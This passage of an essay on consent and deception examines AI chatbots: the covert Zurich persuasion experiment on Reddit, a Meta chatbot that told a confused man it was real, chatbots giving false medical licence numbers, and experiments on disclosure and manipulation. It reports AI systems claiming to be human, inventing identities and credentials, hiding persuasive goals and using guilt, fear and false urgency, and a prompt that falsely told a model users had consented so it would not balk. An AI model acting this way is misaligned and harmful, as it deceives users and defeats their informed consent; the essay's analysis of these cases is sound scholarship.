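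The researchers told the forum's moderators about the study in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the users on 26 April. The moderators called it "an unauthorized experiment". Their statement included a note from the researchers, who apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but said the subject was too important not to study. The researchers also said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it. According to Search Engine Journal, the moderators also objected that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without going back to the university's ethics commission.

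The university at first defended the project. In a response that the moderators quoted, it said the study gave important insights, the risks "(e.g. trauma etc.) are minimal", and suppressing publication would be disproportionate, though it had given the lead researcher a formal warning. Reddit then banned the accounts and threatened legal action. By the time 404 Media published *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university was emphasising that its ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and follow all the platform's rules. That advice wasn't binding. The university promised stricter reviews, and the researchers decided not to publish.

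### A yes that nobody asked for

The people the bots replied to had invited strangers to argue with them by posting. It is open to question whether that invitation extended to software with a made-up past. But they had not been asked, and had not agreed, to be research subjects or to have a model guess their ethnicity from their old comments.

The Reddit users gave no factual consent to the research, unlike Ms. R. and Ellen, who said yes because of a lie, so it doesn't matter here whether a lie was material or concerned the act itself. The users were more like the patient whose surgeon operated on the wrong knee, except that the surgeon made an honest mistake and the researchers acted deliberately.

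The researchers also had to defend themselves differently, writing that disclosing the AI would have made the study "unfeasible". If so, that is a reason for doing the study without consent, but it doesn't show that anyone consented. Ethics committees do sometimes allow research on people who haven't agreed to it when the risk is low and the question is important.

Full disclosure and no disclosure were probably not the only options. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), researchers got informed consent from their participants without telling them whether they would be talking to a person or an AI. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran a covert study with people who had signed up to use a chatbot and were paid for it. For some of them, the chatbot argued against their opinion of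 universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinions only about a tenth as much as one openly persuasive conversation. These participants had at least agreed to take part in something, though we can still question how much consent covers when people aren't told a study's real purpose, as in the hidden-purpose version of Ana's case.

The Zurich researchers would answer that they wanted a real forum because people who know they are being observed may behave differently. That is a fair scientific point, and it may mean some things can't be learned with consent. Their case was still weaker than Facebook's in a notorious earlier study, in which the company altered more than 689,000 users' feeds to affect their moods. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* recalls that defenders of that study could at least argue it complied with Facebook's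 data policy. But Reddit's chief legal officer said the site's user agreement and rules prohibited the Zurich experiment.

In the instructions for the language model that profiled the Reddit users, which 404 Media published, the researchers falsely stated that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", and that the model need not worry about ethics or privacy. Presumably the researchers feared that it would otherwise refuse. A model usually can't check whether a third party has consented, so training it to require consent offers little protection if anyone can satisfy the requirement by claiming to have it.

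### Whether being human is part of the act

It is natural to say that Wongbandue agreed to visit a woman in New York. There was no woman, so the visit was impossible and the lie was about the act itself. But we could also say that he agreed to travel to New York, and that his belief that Billie was human was only his reason for going. He would then resemble the young man in *Fitzpatrick*, who was deceived only about the job at his destination.

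"Visiting a woman" seems the better description, since he had no other business in the city. But it isn't clear that the trip involved consent in the sense of permission, since nobody entered his house or touched him. He decided to go because of a false statement, which fits the law of misrepresentation better than the law of battery. The statement would have to be material, and it obviously was, since he had asked about it repeatedly. His daughter said he probably wouldn't have believed someone was waiting for him if the chatbot hadn't told him it was real.

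His competence to decide is also in doubt, and would be even if every message had been true. Someone who had met him would probably have noticed his confusion, and he had explicitly told the chatbot about it and about his stroke.

The question of consent applies better to the flirtation, because people are entitled to refuse romantic advances and to keep their feelings private. On one view, an intimate conversation is something two people do together. Wongbandue read that someone was blushing because of him, but nobody was. The Irish judge in *Dee* thought that who performs a sexual act is part of its essence. If it matters which man is there, it would be strange if it didn't matter whether there is a man at all.

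But many people knowingly have intimate conversations with software. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2023 the companion app Replika stopped its chatbots from having erotic conversations. The outcry was so severe that the company posted information about suicide prevention, and it eventually restored the feature for existing users. It would be unreasonable to tell those users that they had never had an intimate conversation. So perhaps the act is the same with a human or a chatbot, and being human is a quality that some people care about in a partner, like being single.

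That argument shows there are two kinds of intimate conversation, but not that someone who agrees to one has agreed to both. Alexandra hadn't agreed to sleep with Barry, even though plenty of people knowingly sleep with near strangers. Wongbandue never asked for a romantic role play with a machine. If the conversation needed his consent, there is a fairly strong case that he didn't give it.

The argument that concealing a machine's identity invalidates consent is weaker for a debate. Someone who posts that physics teachers should earn more than English teachers wants to hear objections, and the objection that this would cause resentment in the staff room is just as good if a machine wrote it. The other users go by pseudonyms anyway. The poster might have preferred a human opponent, but she still got the kind of argument she asked for.

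The forum's ban on AI-generated comments doesn't by itself make a human opponent part of what she agreed to. Someone could argue that the ban let her take human opponents for granted, much as the woman having her ears pierced could take a clean needle for granted. But the forum also requires people to be civil, and if someone broke that rule by being rude to her, we wouldn't conclude that she never agreed to a debate.

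Many of the Reddit bots' comments offered personal experience as well as arguments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to classify 1,532 of them. The model classified 43 percent as claiming a personal identity and 65 percent as relying on supposed first-hand experience. These figures are approximate because people mainly checked a different part of the coding. When someone writes that she survived an assault and explains what it taught her, her experience is the evidence, and readers can't weigh it as they would an argument about teachers' pay. If the assault never happened, readers persuaded by her account have changed their minds without evidence.

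Software can also tailor its claimed experience to the listener. Fortune (2025) reported that an earlier Meta character presented itself as queer and Black to the journalist Karen Attiah, but as Italian American to a white friend of hers. This tailoring makes lies about identity highly material, but they are still lies about a reason for changing one's mind, not about whether a debate took place.

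### False medical licences

A chatbot that says it is a doctor claims to be trained and accountable as well as human. A licence number suggests that an official body has checked the holder's competence and can punish them if they harm a patient.

In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued the company behind Character.AI, a site where users talk to customisable characters. In its *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), the Pennsylvania Department of State asks a state court to stop what it calls the unlawful practice of medicine. The state alleges that a character posed as a licensed doctor and gave an investigator false credentials. The state doesn't have to show that any patient was injured, so it could win without a ruling on whether a user's consent was valid.

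White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose*, reports similar results on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI, where characters all gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number when prompted. In some of these tests, the reporter had to write the description that made the character a doctor. A user who does that knows the doctor is invented, but someone worried about a lump who comes across a ready-made "doctor" may not realise this.

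In another lawsuit, the plaintiff's side alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health struggles, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. This allegation is also unproven, and it is a different complaint because a person can give medical advice without a licence and never claim to have one, in which case there may be no lie.

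Suppose a chatbot falsely claims to be a licensed doctor, "Dr. Reed", and a user stops taking her tablets on its advice. A real doctor or a friend could have given her the same advice in the same words. The supposed licence seems to be her reason for following it, and it is a very good reason, so the lie is material under any of the usual tests. But the lie doesn't make the advice a different act from the one she agreed to.

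A false therapist is closer to Scattergood, the stranger whom Mrs. Roberts allowed to witness her giving birth because she took him for a medical man. Someone who tells a supposed therapist about childhood abuse also reveals something private, believing that the listener must keep it confidential. If the listener is really a company's software, and the company keeps the transcript and uses it as it likes, she is mistaken about the nature of the intrusion. That mistake would defeat her consent under section 892B of the Restatement, assuming judges applied the section to private information. A false claim to be licensed therefore seems to damage consent more when the user discloses secrets than when she only receives advice.

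### When a label says AI and the chatbot says otherwise

A Character.AI spokesperson told Reuters that the company prominently informs users that its characters aren't real people. Companies that give such notices might argue that a user who has read one can't reasonably rely on what a character tells her afterwards. The promissory note rule gives this argument some support, since she had a fair chance to find out the truth.

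The argument works well for fiction, but Wongbandue wasn't writing a story. A user who sets up a hospital drama isn't deceived when the surgeon character gives a licence number, and it would spoil the story if he kept adding that he was software. Wongbandue sincerely asked whether anyone was there, which showed that he hadn't learned what he needed to know from the label, and the chatbot's answer contradicted it.

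The notice warned that some messages might be inaccurate but didn't say which, so a reader couldn't use it to tell whether "I'm REAL" was one of them. Meta's rules were stricter about other kinds of falsehood. Global News reports that a chatbot could write a false article claiming that a living British royal had chlamydia, but only if it added that the information was untrue. By that standard, the chatbot should have put a correction next to "I'm REAL".

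Repeating the AI label would help some users, since the first notice can scroll out of view. New York requires companion chatbots to disclose that they aren't human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours. But within three hours, a user can ask whether the chatbot is real, believe it when it says yes, and leave home to meet it.

A general label identifying a chatbot as an AI doesn't protect users from lies that are consistent with the label. Suppose every screen of Ana's health app clearly labels the assistant as an AI. When she asks who will see her records, the assistant answers that only a licensed nurse, who checks everything it does, will read them. There is no nurse, so Ana is deceived about who will have access to her medical history, even though she read and believed the label.

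Berzuk and colleagues raise a more basic doubt, that people may respond to a machine as if it were a person even when they know it isn't one. They are writing mainly about robots with bodies, which they think affect people more strongly than characters on a screen, and they compare these attachments to the ones people form with film characters. But people who cry over a film don't usually try to meet its characters. Knowing that Billie was software might not have stopped Wongbandue from growing fond of her, but it would probably have stopped him from running for a train to visit her.

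## An experiment in telling users what a chatbot is trying to do

Wongbandue needed to know that Billie was software. Most chatbot users already know they are talking to software, but they may not know what its operator has told it to do. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested whether telling them makes a difference.

In July 2026 the researchers had 1,500 UK adults each talk to a chatbot about one of 60 policies. Participants first rated the policy on three sliders from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a single score. The chatbot, which ran on a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, then argued for the policy for two to six rounds, and the participants rated it again. The chatbot's instructions, which had worked well in an earlier experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, were to persuade people with facts and evidence and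 not to tell them that persuasion was its goal.

An automated fact-check found 12,681 factual claims by the chatbot and rated 95.7 percent of them accurate. The experiment therefore closely matches the fourth version of Ana's case, in which every statement is true and only the purpose is hidden.

### One chatbot, three disclosures

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr randomly divided the participants into three groups. The first saw an ordinary chat window. The second had to spend at least ten seconds on a card that carried the European Union's "AI generated" badge and said they were about to talk to a chatbot, not a person. A banner repeated this throughout the chat.

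The third group saw the same card with added text stating that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion", which policy it would promote, what kind of evidence it would use, and that it had instructions not to mention its goal. The card also quoted those instructions.

Random assignment matters because people who choose to read a warning may be more sceptical to begin with. The groups did not differ significantly in age, politics, starting attitudes or anything else the researchers checked. The server that ran the chatbot received no information about group assignments, so the chatbot couldn't argue harder with some groups than with others. Any difference in the results should therefore come from the disclosure.

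| | No disclosure | AI label | AI label and purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift towards the policy (0–100 scale) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Agreement with "I feel deceived by my conversation partner" (1–7) | 1.78 | 1.74 | 2.02 |
| Used a phrase such as "I disagree" or "not convinced" in the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

Disclosing the chatbot's purpose cut its influence roughly in half. Compared with the label alone, disclosure reduced it by 6.8 points (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3), and estimated influence fell for all 60 policies.

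A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that the label had no effect, because a study with too few participants can miss a real difference. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used an equivalence test. They decided in advance that a difference of less than 3.7 points in either direction would be too small to matter, then checked whether they could rule out anything larger. After adjusting for starting attitudes, they estimated the label's effect at 0.06 points, with a 90 percent confidence interval from −1.97 to 2.08. The whole interval lies within the 3.7-point limits, so the label made practically no difference.

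The third group also agreed more strongly that the chatbot had tried to manipulate them, by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale. The label alone again had practically no effect. People in the third group thought of more counterarguments, rated the chatbot as less likeable and wanted tougher penalties for the campaign behind it, but they were not significantly angrier.

Few people in any group felt deceived. This is weak evidence that nobody was, because people in the first two groups could not resent an instruction they didn't know about. It would be better to show them the instruction after the chat and then ask whether they felt deceived.

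### Reveal and compare

The experiment suggests a way to find out whether a hidden fact is material. Researchers can reveal the fact to a random half of the people who face the same request. If the two halves respond differently, the fact mattered. Judges usually have to guess how a reasonable person would have reacted to the truth, but a company can test this by running the same chatbot with thousands of people and showing half of them its written instructions.

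On this test, the chatbot's purpose was material, but the fact that it was an AI was not. The second finding is limited, however, because even in the group that saw no label, 98 percent said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, and almost 30 percent falsely remembered seeing a label. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people would have reacted if they had believed they were talking to a human, as Wongbandue did.

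The evidence about written messages is somewhat better. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested AI-written arguments about public policies on 1,601 Americans, who were told that the author was an AI model, told that it was a human expert, or told nothing about the author. The arguments were about equally persuasive in all three cases. This supports the view that a person's consent to a debate does not depend on the other side being human, but it is not evidence about romance.

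The result about purpose also needs careful interpretation, because the UK experiment measured changes in attitude rather than consent. Participants didn't give the chatbot permission to do anything, and someone's support for a policy can rise by 13 points without them coming close to signing a petition for it.

Another difficulty is that the result is an average. A reduction of 6.8 points could mean that everyone moved about seven points less, or that a quarter of the participants moved 27 points less and the rest were unaffected. An average may be enough to judge materiality in law, but not to identify Dougherty's deal breakers, which differ from person to person.

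An experiment on real requests could better measure deal breakers by counting how many people agree. Suppose 60 out of 100 users agree to share their records when a fee isn't mentioned, and 45 out of 100 agree when they know about it. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the fee was decisive for at least 15 people in every 100, or a quarter of those who agreed without knowing. The true number could be higher, because a few people might agree only if the company is frank about the fee, which would offset some of the refusals. But the experiment would not show which of the 60 people would have refused had they known about the fee.

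### The fact or the warning

The third group's card combined the chatbot's aim, its method and its instruction to conceal the aim. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that they can't separate their effects. The instruction to conceal may account for much of the combined effect, since it is alarming to read that someone has told a chatbot to keep its goal from you.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) comes closest to replicating the UK experiment, and its results make this worry more serious. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, Orchinik and Rand warned some participants that language models can have motives other than giving accurate information and that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. Chatbots then argued with participants about politics. The warnings reduced attitude change by 48 percent,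 about the same reduction as in the UK experiment.

But the general warning included nothing about the particular chatbot. In the second experiment, another group read the warning and also which side their chatbot had instructions to argue for, and this addition made no significant difference. Once warned, participants may have worked out the chatbot's aim, since it usually argued against their opinion. Still, if a general warning works as well as revealing the hidden fact, a change in people's responses doesn't show that the fact caused it. A better experiment would include a group that reads an equally alarming warning without the fact, and perhaps another that reads the fact in neutral language.

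People may also react to a disclosure by dismissing good arguments. In DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk 2,144 Americans out of economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data was skewed against their own party. The strongest warning, which added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from the other side, reduced persuasion by 28 percent. Of the participants who saw no warning, 34 percent completely reversed their view, compared with 22 percent of those who saw the strongest warning.

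A photograph of Altman has no bearing on whether tax cuts pay for themselves, so a changed response shows only that people cared about a fact, whether or not they should have. How much this matters depends on the theory of consent. Under a reasonable-person test, some reactions can count as unreasonable. On Dougherty's view, a deal breaker counts even if it is silly.

It was probably reasonable to be warier of the chatbot in the UK experiment, even though nearly everything it said was true, because it had been instructed to build a case for one side. Someone who hears only true points in favour of a policy should expect there to be true points against it, and should change their view less than if a neutral adviser had told them the same things. The experiment can't show whether 6.3 points was the right amount.

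### Sponsored books, flattery and autocomplete

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 e-book readers in the United States pick a book that they expected to receive, after secretly designating a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When participants used a search engine that listed sponsored books first, 22.4 percent chose one, compared with 61.2 percent when a chatbot tried to persuade them to.

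In another version, participants read beforehand that the chatbot would promote some books, and those books carried a "Sponsored" label. Still, 55.5 percent chose one, and the drop of 5.7 points from the unlabelled version was not statistically significant. This seems to conflict with the UK result, but Salvi and colleagues didn't run an equivalence test. They designed the study to detect differences of about ten points, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. They also collected data for the labelled and unlabelled versions in separate waves.

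Book buyers may not care much about sponsorship, since a sponsored novel can still be good. Or participants may not have taken in the disclosure. When those in the labelled version were later asked which books the chatbot had favoured, they scored only 35 percent on average. Researchers who test a disclosure need to check that people have taken it in. In the UK experiment, 79 percent of the third group correctly remembered the disclosure about the chatbot's purpose.

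Salvi and colleagues also asked the same participants to choose between keeping their book and taking a dollar, then told them which books were sponsored and let them choose again. After the persuasive chats, the share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points, which the researchers call modest. But only about a third had first chosen the book, so the drop amounts to roughly one in seven of them. After the ordinary search, the share fell by about one point, which was not significant.

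This kind of comparison has the advantage of following individuals, but the second choice is better evidence about whether people would cancel an agreement than about whether they validly made it. Someone who keeps a book after learning that the chatbot was pushing it might not have picked it if she had known. Bromwich and Millum made the same point about Riya, whose later indifference to Owen's marriage didn't validate her earlier consent.

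Warnings did little in two other settings. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 2,610 people discussed a real quarrel from their lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong made them trust it a little less, but didn't significantly change how right they thought they were or how willing they were to make amends.

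In another study, summarised in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues*, people who were given biased autocomplete suggestions while writing about social issues moved towards the views suggested. Telling them about the bias, before or after, didn't prevent this; their attitudes "still shifted," Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American.

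One explanation for the mixed results is that a warning helps people argue back, which is only useful if there is an argument to answer. The people in the UK experiment who knew the purpose thought of more counterarguments, and so did the Americans who read that ChatGPT was biased against them. It is harder for people to argue with a compliment, or with a sentence they have partly written themselves. This explanation fits the studies, but none of them tested it directly.

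If it is right, reveal-and-compare can miss facts that matter. Suppose someone would have refused to use a writing assistant if she had known it was biased, but once she is using it, her attitudes shift by the same amount whether or not she knows. To detect this, the researchers would need to tell people about the bias before they decide whether to use the assistant, and count how many decline.

### What Article 50 requires

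The UK experiment ended two days before a rule in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. The rule requires companies that provide chatbots and similar systems to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI. Other parts of the article deal with AI-generated media and with systems that recognise emotions. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

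The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain the duty in detail but are not binding. The notice has to come by the start of the first interaction. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is a vague word like "assistant". One clear notice will usually do, but riskier uses, such as health advice and AI companions, will probably need reminders. A chatbot also has to disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks about its nature or seems confused about it, which would have ruled out Billie's answer to Wongbandue.

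Companies don't have to give notice if it is obvious that the system is an AI. The Commission limits this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left", and says that companies can't rely on it where the public includes people who are more easily confused, such as children and some elderly people. This caution seems right, even though 98 percent of people in the experiment recognised the chatbot without a label. If a service has a million users and 2 percent aren't sure what they are talking to, 20,000 people are unsure. A label could be essential to them and still have no measurable effect on the average.

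For everyone else, Article 50 requires a chatbot to disclose that it is AI, which made no difference in the experiment. It doesn't require the chatbot to disclose what it is trying to achieve, which did make a difference. The guidelines come closest to this in a passage on AI agents, which should disclose whom they are acting for as well as that they are AI. That would help someone negotiating with another person's agent. But a user who knows which company runs her assistant may still not know that the company earns money when she says yes.

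Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require an advertisement to be labeled as one and to name its sponsor. They would keep the AI label and add a disclosure of the chatbot's purpose. They also want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit, since a company could otherwise describe its chatbot's purpose however it liked. People may also stop noticing a disclosure they see every day, and each participant in the experiment saw it only once.

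### When silence counts as deception

A fact can be material without anyone having a duty to disclose it. In *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817), a New Orleans merchant learned that the War of 1812 had ended before the public did, and he bought tobacco just before its price rose. The news was plainly material, since the seller would have asked for more money had he known it. The US Supreme Court nevertheless held that the merchant didn't have to share it, though he wasn't allowed to mislead the seller. So even a perfect reveal-and-compare experiment would settle only whether a fact is material, and not whether there was a duty to disclose it.

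One exception to the merchant's freedom is the half-truth, as when the land seller described his title but left out the appeal. Chatbots can do something similar by choosing what to emphasise. In the book experiment, the models rarely fabricated claims outright. They mostly praised the sponsored books at length, tailored the praise to the reader, and gave the other books a flat description or a list of reservations. Even if every sentence in such a chat were defensible, the reader would still come away with the false impression that the chatbot had compared the books on their merits.

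Silence can also count as a false statement when the other person is mistaken about something basic. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a party who knows about such a mistake has to correct it if staying silent would fall short of good faith and fair dealing. For example, someone selling land must disclose the rubbish buried under it if he knows the buyer is unaware of it. The rule helps less against hidden motives, because people don't usually assume that a seller is disinterested.

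They do make that assumption about their doctors. The Restatement also requires people to disclose a fact to someone who is entitled to know it because of a relationship of trust, and the California Supreme Court applied a similar principle to a hidden motive in *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990). John Moore had leukaemia, and his doctor recommended removing his spleen. Moore alleged that the doctor had not told him of plans to use his cells for research and profit. The court held that a doctor must disclose research and financial interests that could affect his medical judgement. Moore could sue for lack of informed consent, even though he had received the operation he agreed to and had a medical reason for it.

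European consumer law covers some hidden motives even where there is no relationship of trust. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a business misleads by omission if it fails to make its commercial intent clear, the context doesn't make it clear either, and the average consumer is likely to make a decision she would not otherwise have made. Reveal-and-compare measures something very close to that last condition.

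### Ana and the hidden fee

In the fourth version of the records example, the hidden purpose is to win Ana's agreement for a fee. The label "AI assistant" at the top of the screen would not help her, since she already knows she is talking to an AI.

The fee is probably material, because a reasonable patient would want to know whether her adviser earns money from her answer. The UK experiment gives some reason to think that knowing would make her more careful. This evidence is indirect, since agreeing to a medical transfer differs from forming an opinion about a policy or accepting a free book. Her health company could test the effect directly by telling a random half of its users about the fee and comparing how many in each half agree.

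Whether the assistant had to mention the fee depends on its role. If Ana were talking to the clinic's own sales chatbot, she could work out that the clinic wanted her as a patient. But she is using a health assistant that presumably offers to look after her interests, and it may know more about her health than most of her friends do. If it recommends the clinic for its short waiting times and leaves out the fee, it gives her a half-truth about its reasons. Ana's position is then much like Moore's. It is unclear whether courts would hold a software company to a doctor's duties, but a company that invites the kind of trust people place in doctors has a weak claim to a tobacco merchant's freedom to stay silent.

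Ana's permission for the transfer probably stands until she learns about the fee, at which point she can cancel the agreement and have the clinic delete her records. The records go to the clinic she chose, and the fee doesn't change who reads them. As with the lie about her doctor's request, her permission survives section 892B if the clinic is going to treat her and the fee hasn't led the assistant to recommend somewhere worse. Dougherty would disagree if the fee was a deal breaker for her, and *Moore* gives him some support, since the court treated a hidden financial interest as a defect in the consent itself.

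The company might object that a notice about the fee would scare people away from a clinic that would do them good. The American experiments suggest it could. But the notice could also explain why the clinic is a good choice, and Ana could weigh those reasons against the fee. If the company expects many users to refuse once they know about the fee, it has good reason to think the fee is material.

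## Google DeepMind's tests and the definition of AI manipulation

If the company behind Ana's health app wants to check whether its assistant manipulates people, it first has to decide what to count. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro model. They counted how often the model used manipulative tactics, and how often people changed their minds, signed something or spent money after talking to it.

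### Cards, chatbots and a covert goal

The researchers ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. In each country, one experiment covered public policy, one covered investments and one covered health supplements. Participants first marked their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the health experiments, for example, some compared a sleeping tablet that works within 20 minutes but leaves many users groggy with a gentler one that takes an hour or more.

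Akbulut and colleagues then randomly assigned about a third of the participants to read six cards that favoured one side. Another third discussed the topic with Gemini, which had a covert goal of persuading them of one side and instructions not to invent facts or deceive them. The rest also discussed it with Gemini, which had the same covert goal but explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics.

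Afterwards, participants marked their view again. If someone had started on the opposite side, the researchers checked whether she had crossed the midpoint. If she had started on the favoured side or in the middle, they checked whether she had moved at least half the remaining distance to the favoured end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80.

The experiments also measured whether participants would act. People in the policy experiments could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. People in the investment experiments could consult a financial adviser and stake bonus money on their chosen funds, and those in the health experiments could consult a health adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial of a supplement. The researchers explained at the end that the campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious. These measures are closer to consent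 than the attitude ratings in the UK disclosure experiment, because a person agrees to sign or pay.

| | Cards | Chatbot with a covert goal | Chatbot also told to use tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides on the policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Switched to the other fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Switched to the other supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Signed the petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Donated bonus money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
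| Invested bonus money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Spent bonus money on a supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The figures for switching cover only people who started on the opposite side.

Gemini was most effective on investments and least effective on health. The health cards it was compared with, which looked like reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive. Participants also found Gemini more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health than about the other topics, which the researchers suspect was partly due to its safety training. Gemini's weaker result on health therefore doesn't show that people are good at resisting manipulation on that topic.

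Participants' beliefs poorly predicted their behavior. The chatbot with tactics got more people to switch supplements than the cards did, but only slightly more people paid for one. The differences in donations weren't statistically significant either. Indian participants were more likely than British or American ones to commit money in the policy and health experiments, even though fewer of them had strengthened their beliefs.

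Participants also rated how strongly they agreed that the chatbot's main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves. When the chatbot had a covert goal of promoting one fund, the average rating was 3.8 out of 5. People tend to assume that an assistant is acting in their interest, which is why Ana's hidden-purpose case is troubling.

### Why more tactics did not bring more success

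To count tactics, the researchers had another language model check Gemini's replies in the policy experiments for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises, false urgency or scarcity, pressure to conform, maligning a group of people, making the user doubt her own perception, and making her doubt those around her, such as friends or the news media. At least one cue appeared in 30.3 percent of replies when the researchers told Gemini to use them, and in 8.8 percent when they gave it only the covert goal.

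Gemini used some manipulative tactics without being told to. But using them more than three times as often made no significant difference to whether people changed their minds about a policy, signed the petition or donated. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change, while maligning a group and casting doubt on other sources were associated with more.

Appeals to guilt may annoy people. Or Gemini may have used them when someone was already resisting, in which case the resistance led to the appeals. An experiment that assigned individual tactics at random could distinguish between these explanations.

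The measure of success also includes honest persuasion, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call it "persuasive efficacy." Someone who switched funds because the chatbot explained the risks well counts the same as someone who switched because it frightened them. Comparing the chatbot with cards doesn't separate the two, because a conversation can teach people more than a card can. A chatbot with no side to promote would be a better comparison, but the researchers included one only in conversations with simulated users, where 1.9 percent of its replies contained a cue.

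The researchers' finding about frequency is also limited to the policy experiments, the only ones in which they counted cues. In the health experiments, the instruction to use tactics significantly raised the share of people who switched, from 41 to 55 percent, so tactics may well have worked there.

The counts are also uncertain. The judging model was about 95 percent accurate on clear examples, but it agreed with lay raters on only 57 percent of difficult ones. Experts who reviewed some of the difficult examples agreed with the model slightly more often than with the lay raters, but their agreement with the model was only 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

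None of the eight cues is a plain false statement, which is the most serious gap for questions of consent. If an assistant calmly told Ana that her doctor had asked for her records when he hadn't, the cue count would probably be zero. The researchers' definition of manipulation includes misrepresenting information, so the count measures only part of what they define.

### Rival definitions

Akbulut and colleagues start from the common idea that manipulation bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning, and add that it must do so deliberately. They build on *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), which defines an AI output as manipulative if it is likely to influence someone by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making.

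Both papers distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is what manipulation does to a person's reasoning, and outcome harm is the damage that follows if persuasion succeeds. Honest persuasion can cause outcome harm without process harm. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who is persuaded to feed a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Attempted manipulation can also do process harm even if it fails or leaves its target better off. This distinction matters for consent because tricking a patient into an operation undermines her consent even if the operation cures her. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, bans manipulative techniques only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

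The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts most philosophical accounts of manipulation into three families. On the first, manipulation bypasses reason, often because the influence is hidden, as in subliminal advertising. On the second, it is trickery that gives someone a faulty belief, emotion or reason, as when Iago makes Othello jealous. On the third, it is pressure that falls short of coercion, as when a doctor makes clear he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. Each view fits some cases but misses others. Several philosophers therefore define manipulation as trickery or pressure, but that doesn't explain what the two have in common.

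*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four features that a definition of manipulation might use: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to change people if doing so would increase its reward in training. If the developer of Ana's assistant rewards it whenever a user agrees, its messages affect what she believes, which affects her answer, which determines the reward. A developer can spot this incentive before the assistant has misled anyone, so examining how a system is trained can help prevent manipulation, although Carroll and colleagues point out that a system may have an incentive and never act on it.

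They think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. When a person knows about the influence, they call it persuasion if she accepts it and coercion if she doesn't. But then Ana, who gives in to repeated guilt-inducing messages in the fifth version, is either persuaded or coerced. Neither seems right, since the messages haven't convinced her and she could have closed the app.

*Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) defines deception and manipulation only by their effect on the user. A statement is deceptive if it tends to move her beliefs further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which she has seen all the relevant publicly available information and has had enough time to think. It is manipulative if it does the same to her choices.

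Suppose Ana thinks a clinic has a 40 percent chance of being able to help her, but would say 60 percent under semi-ideal conditions. A message that raises her estimate to 75 percent isn't deceptive, because she ends up 15 points from 60 percent instead of 20. If the message raises it to 90 percent, it is deceptive, because she ends up 30 points away.

This approach doesn't require anyone to work out what a model believes or intends, and its standard is the user's own considered judgement rather than an expert's view of what is good for her. It also covers misleading truths and open pressure. But Ana's hidden fee is a problem for it, because a private contract between her app and a clinic isn't public information. Tarsney separately proposes that companies disclose the prompts behind AI-generated content, which would help. His definition could also be expanded to include relevant facts that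 only the company knows.

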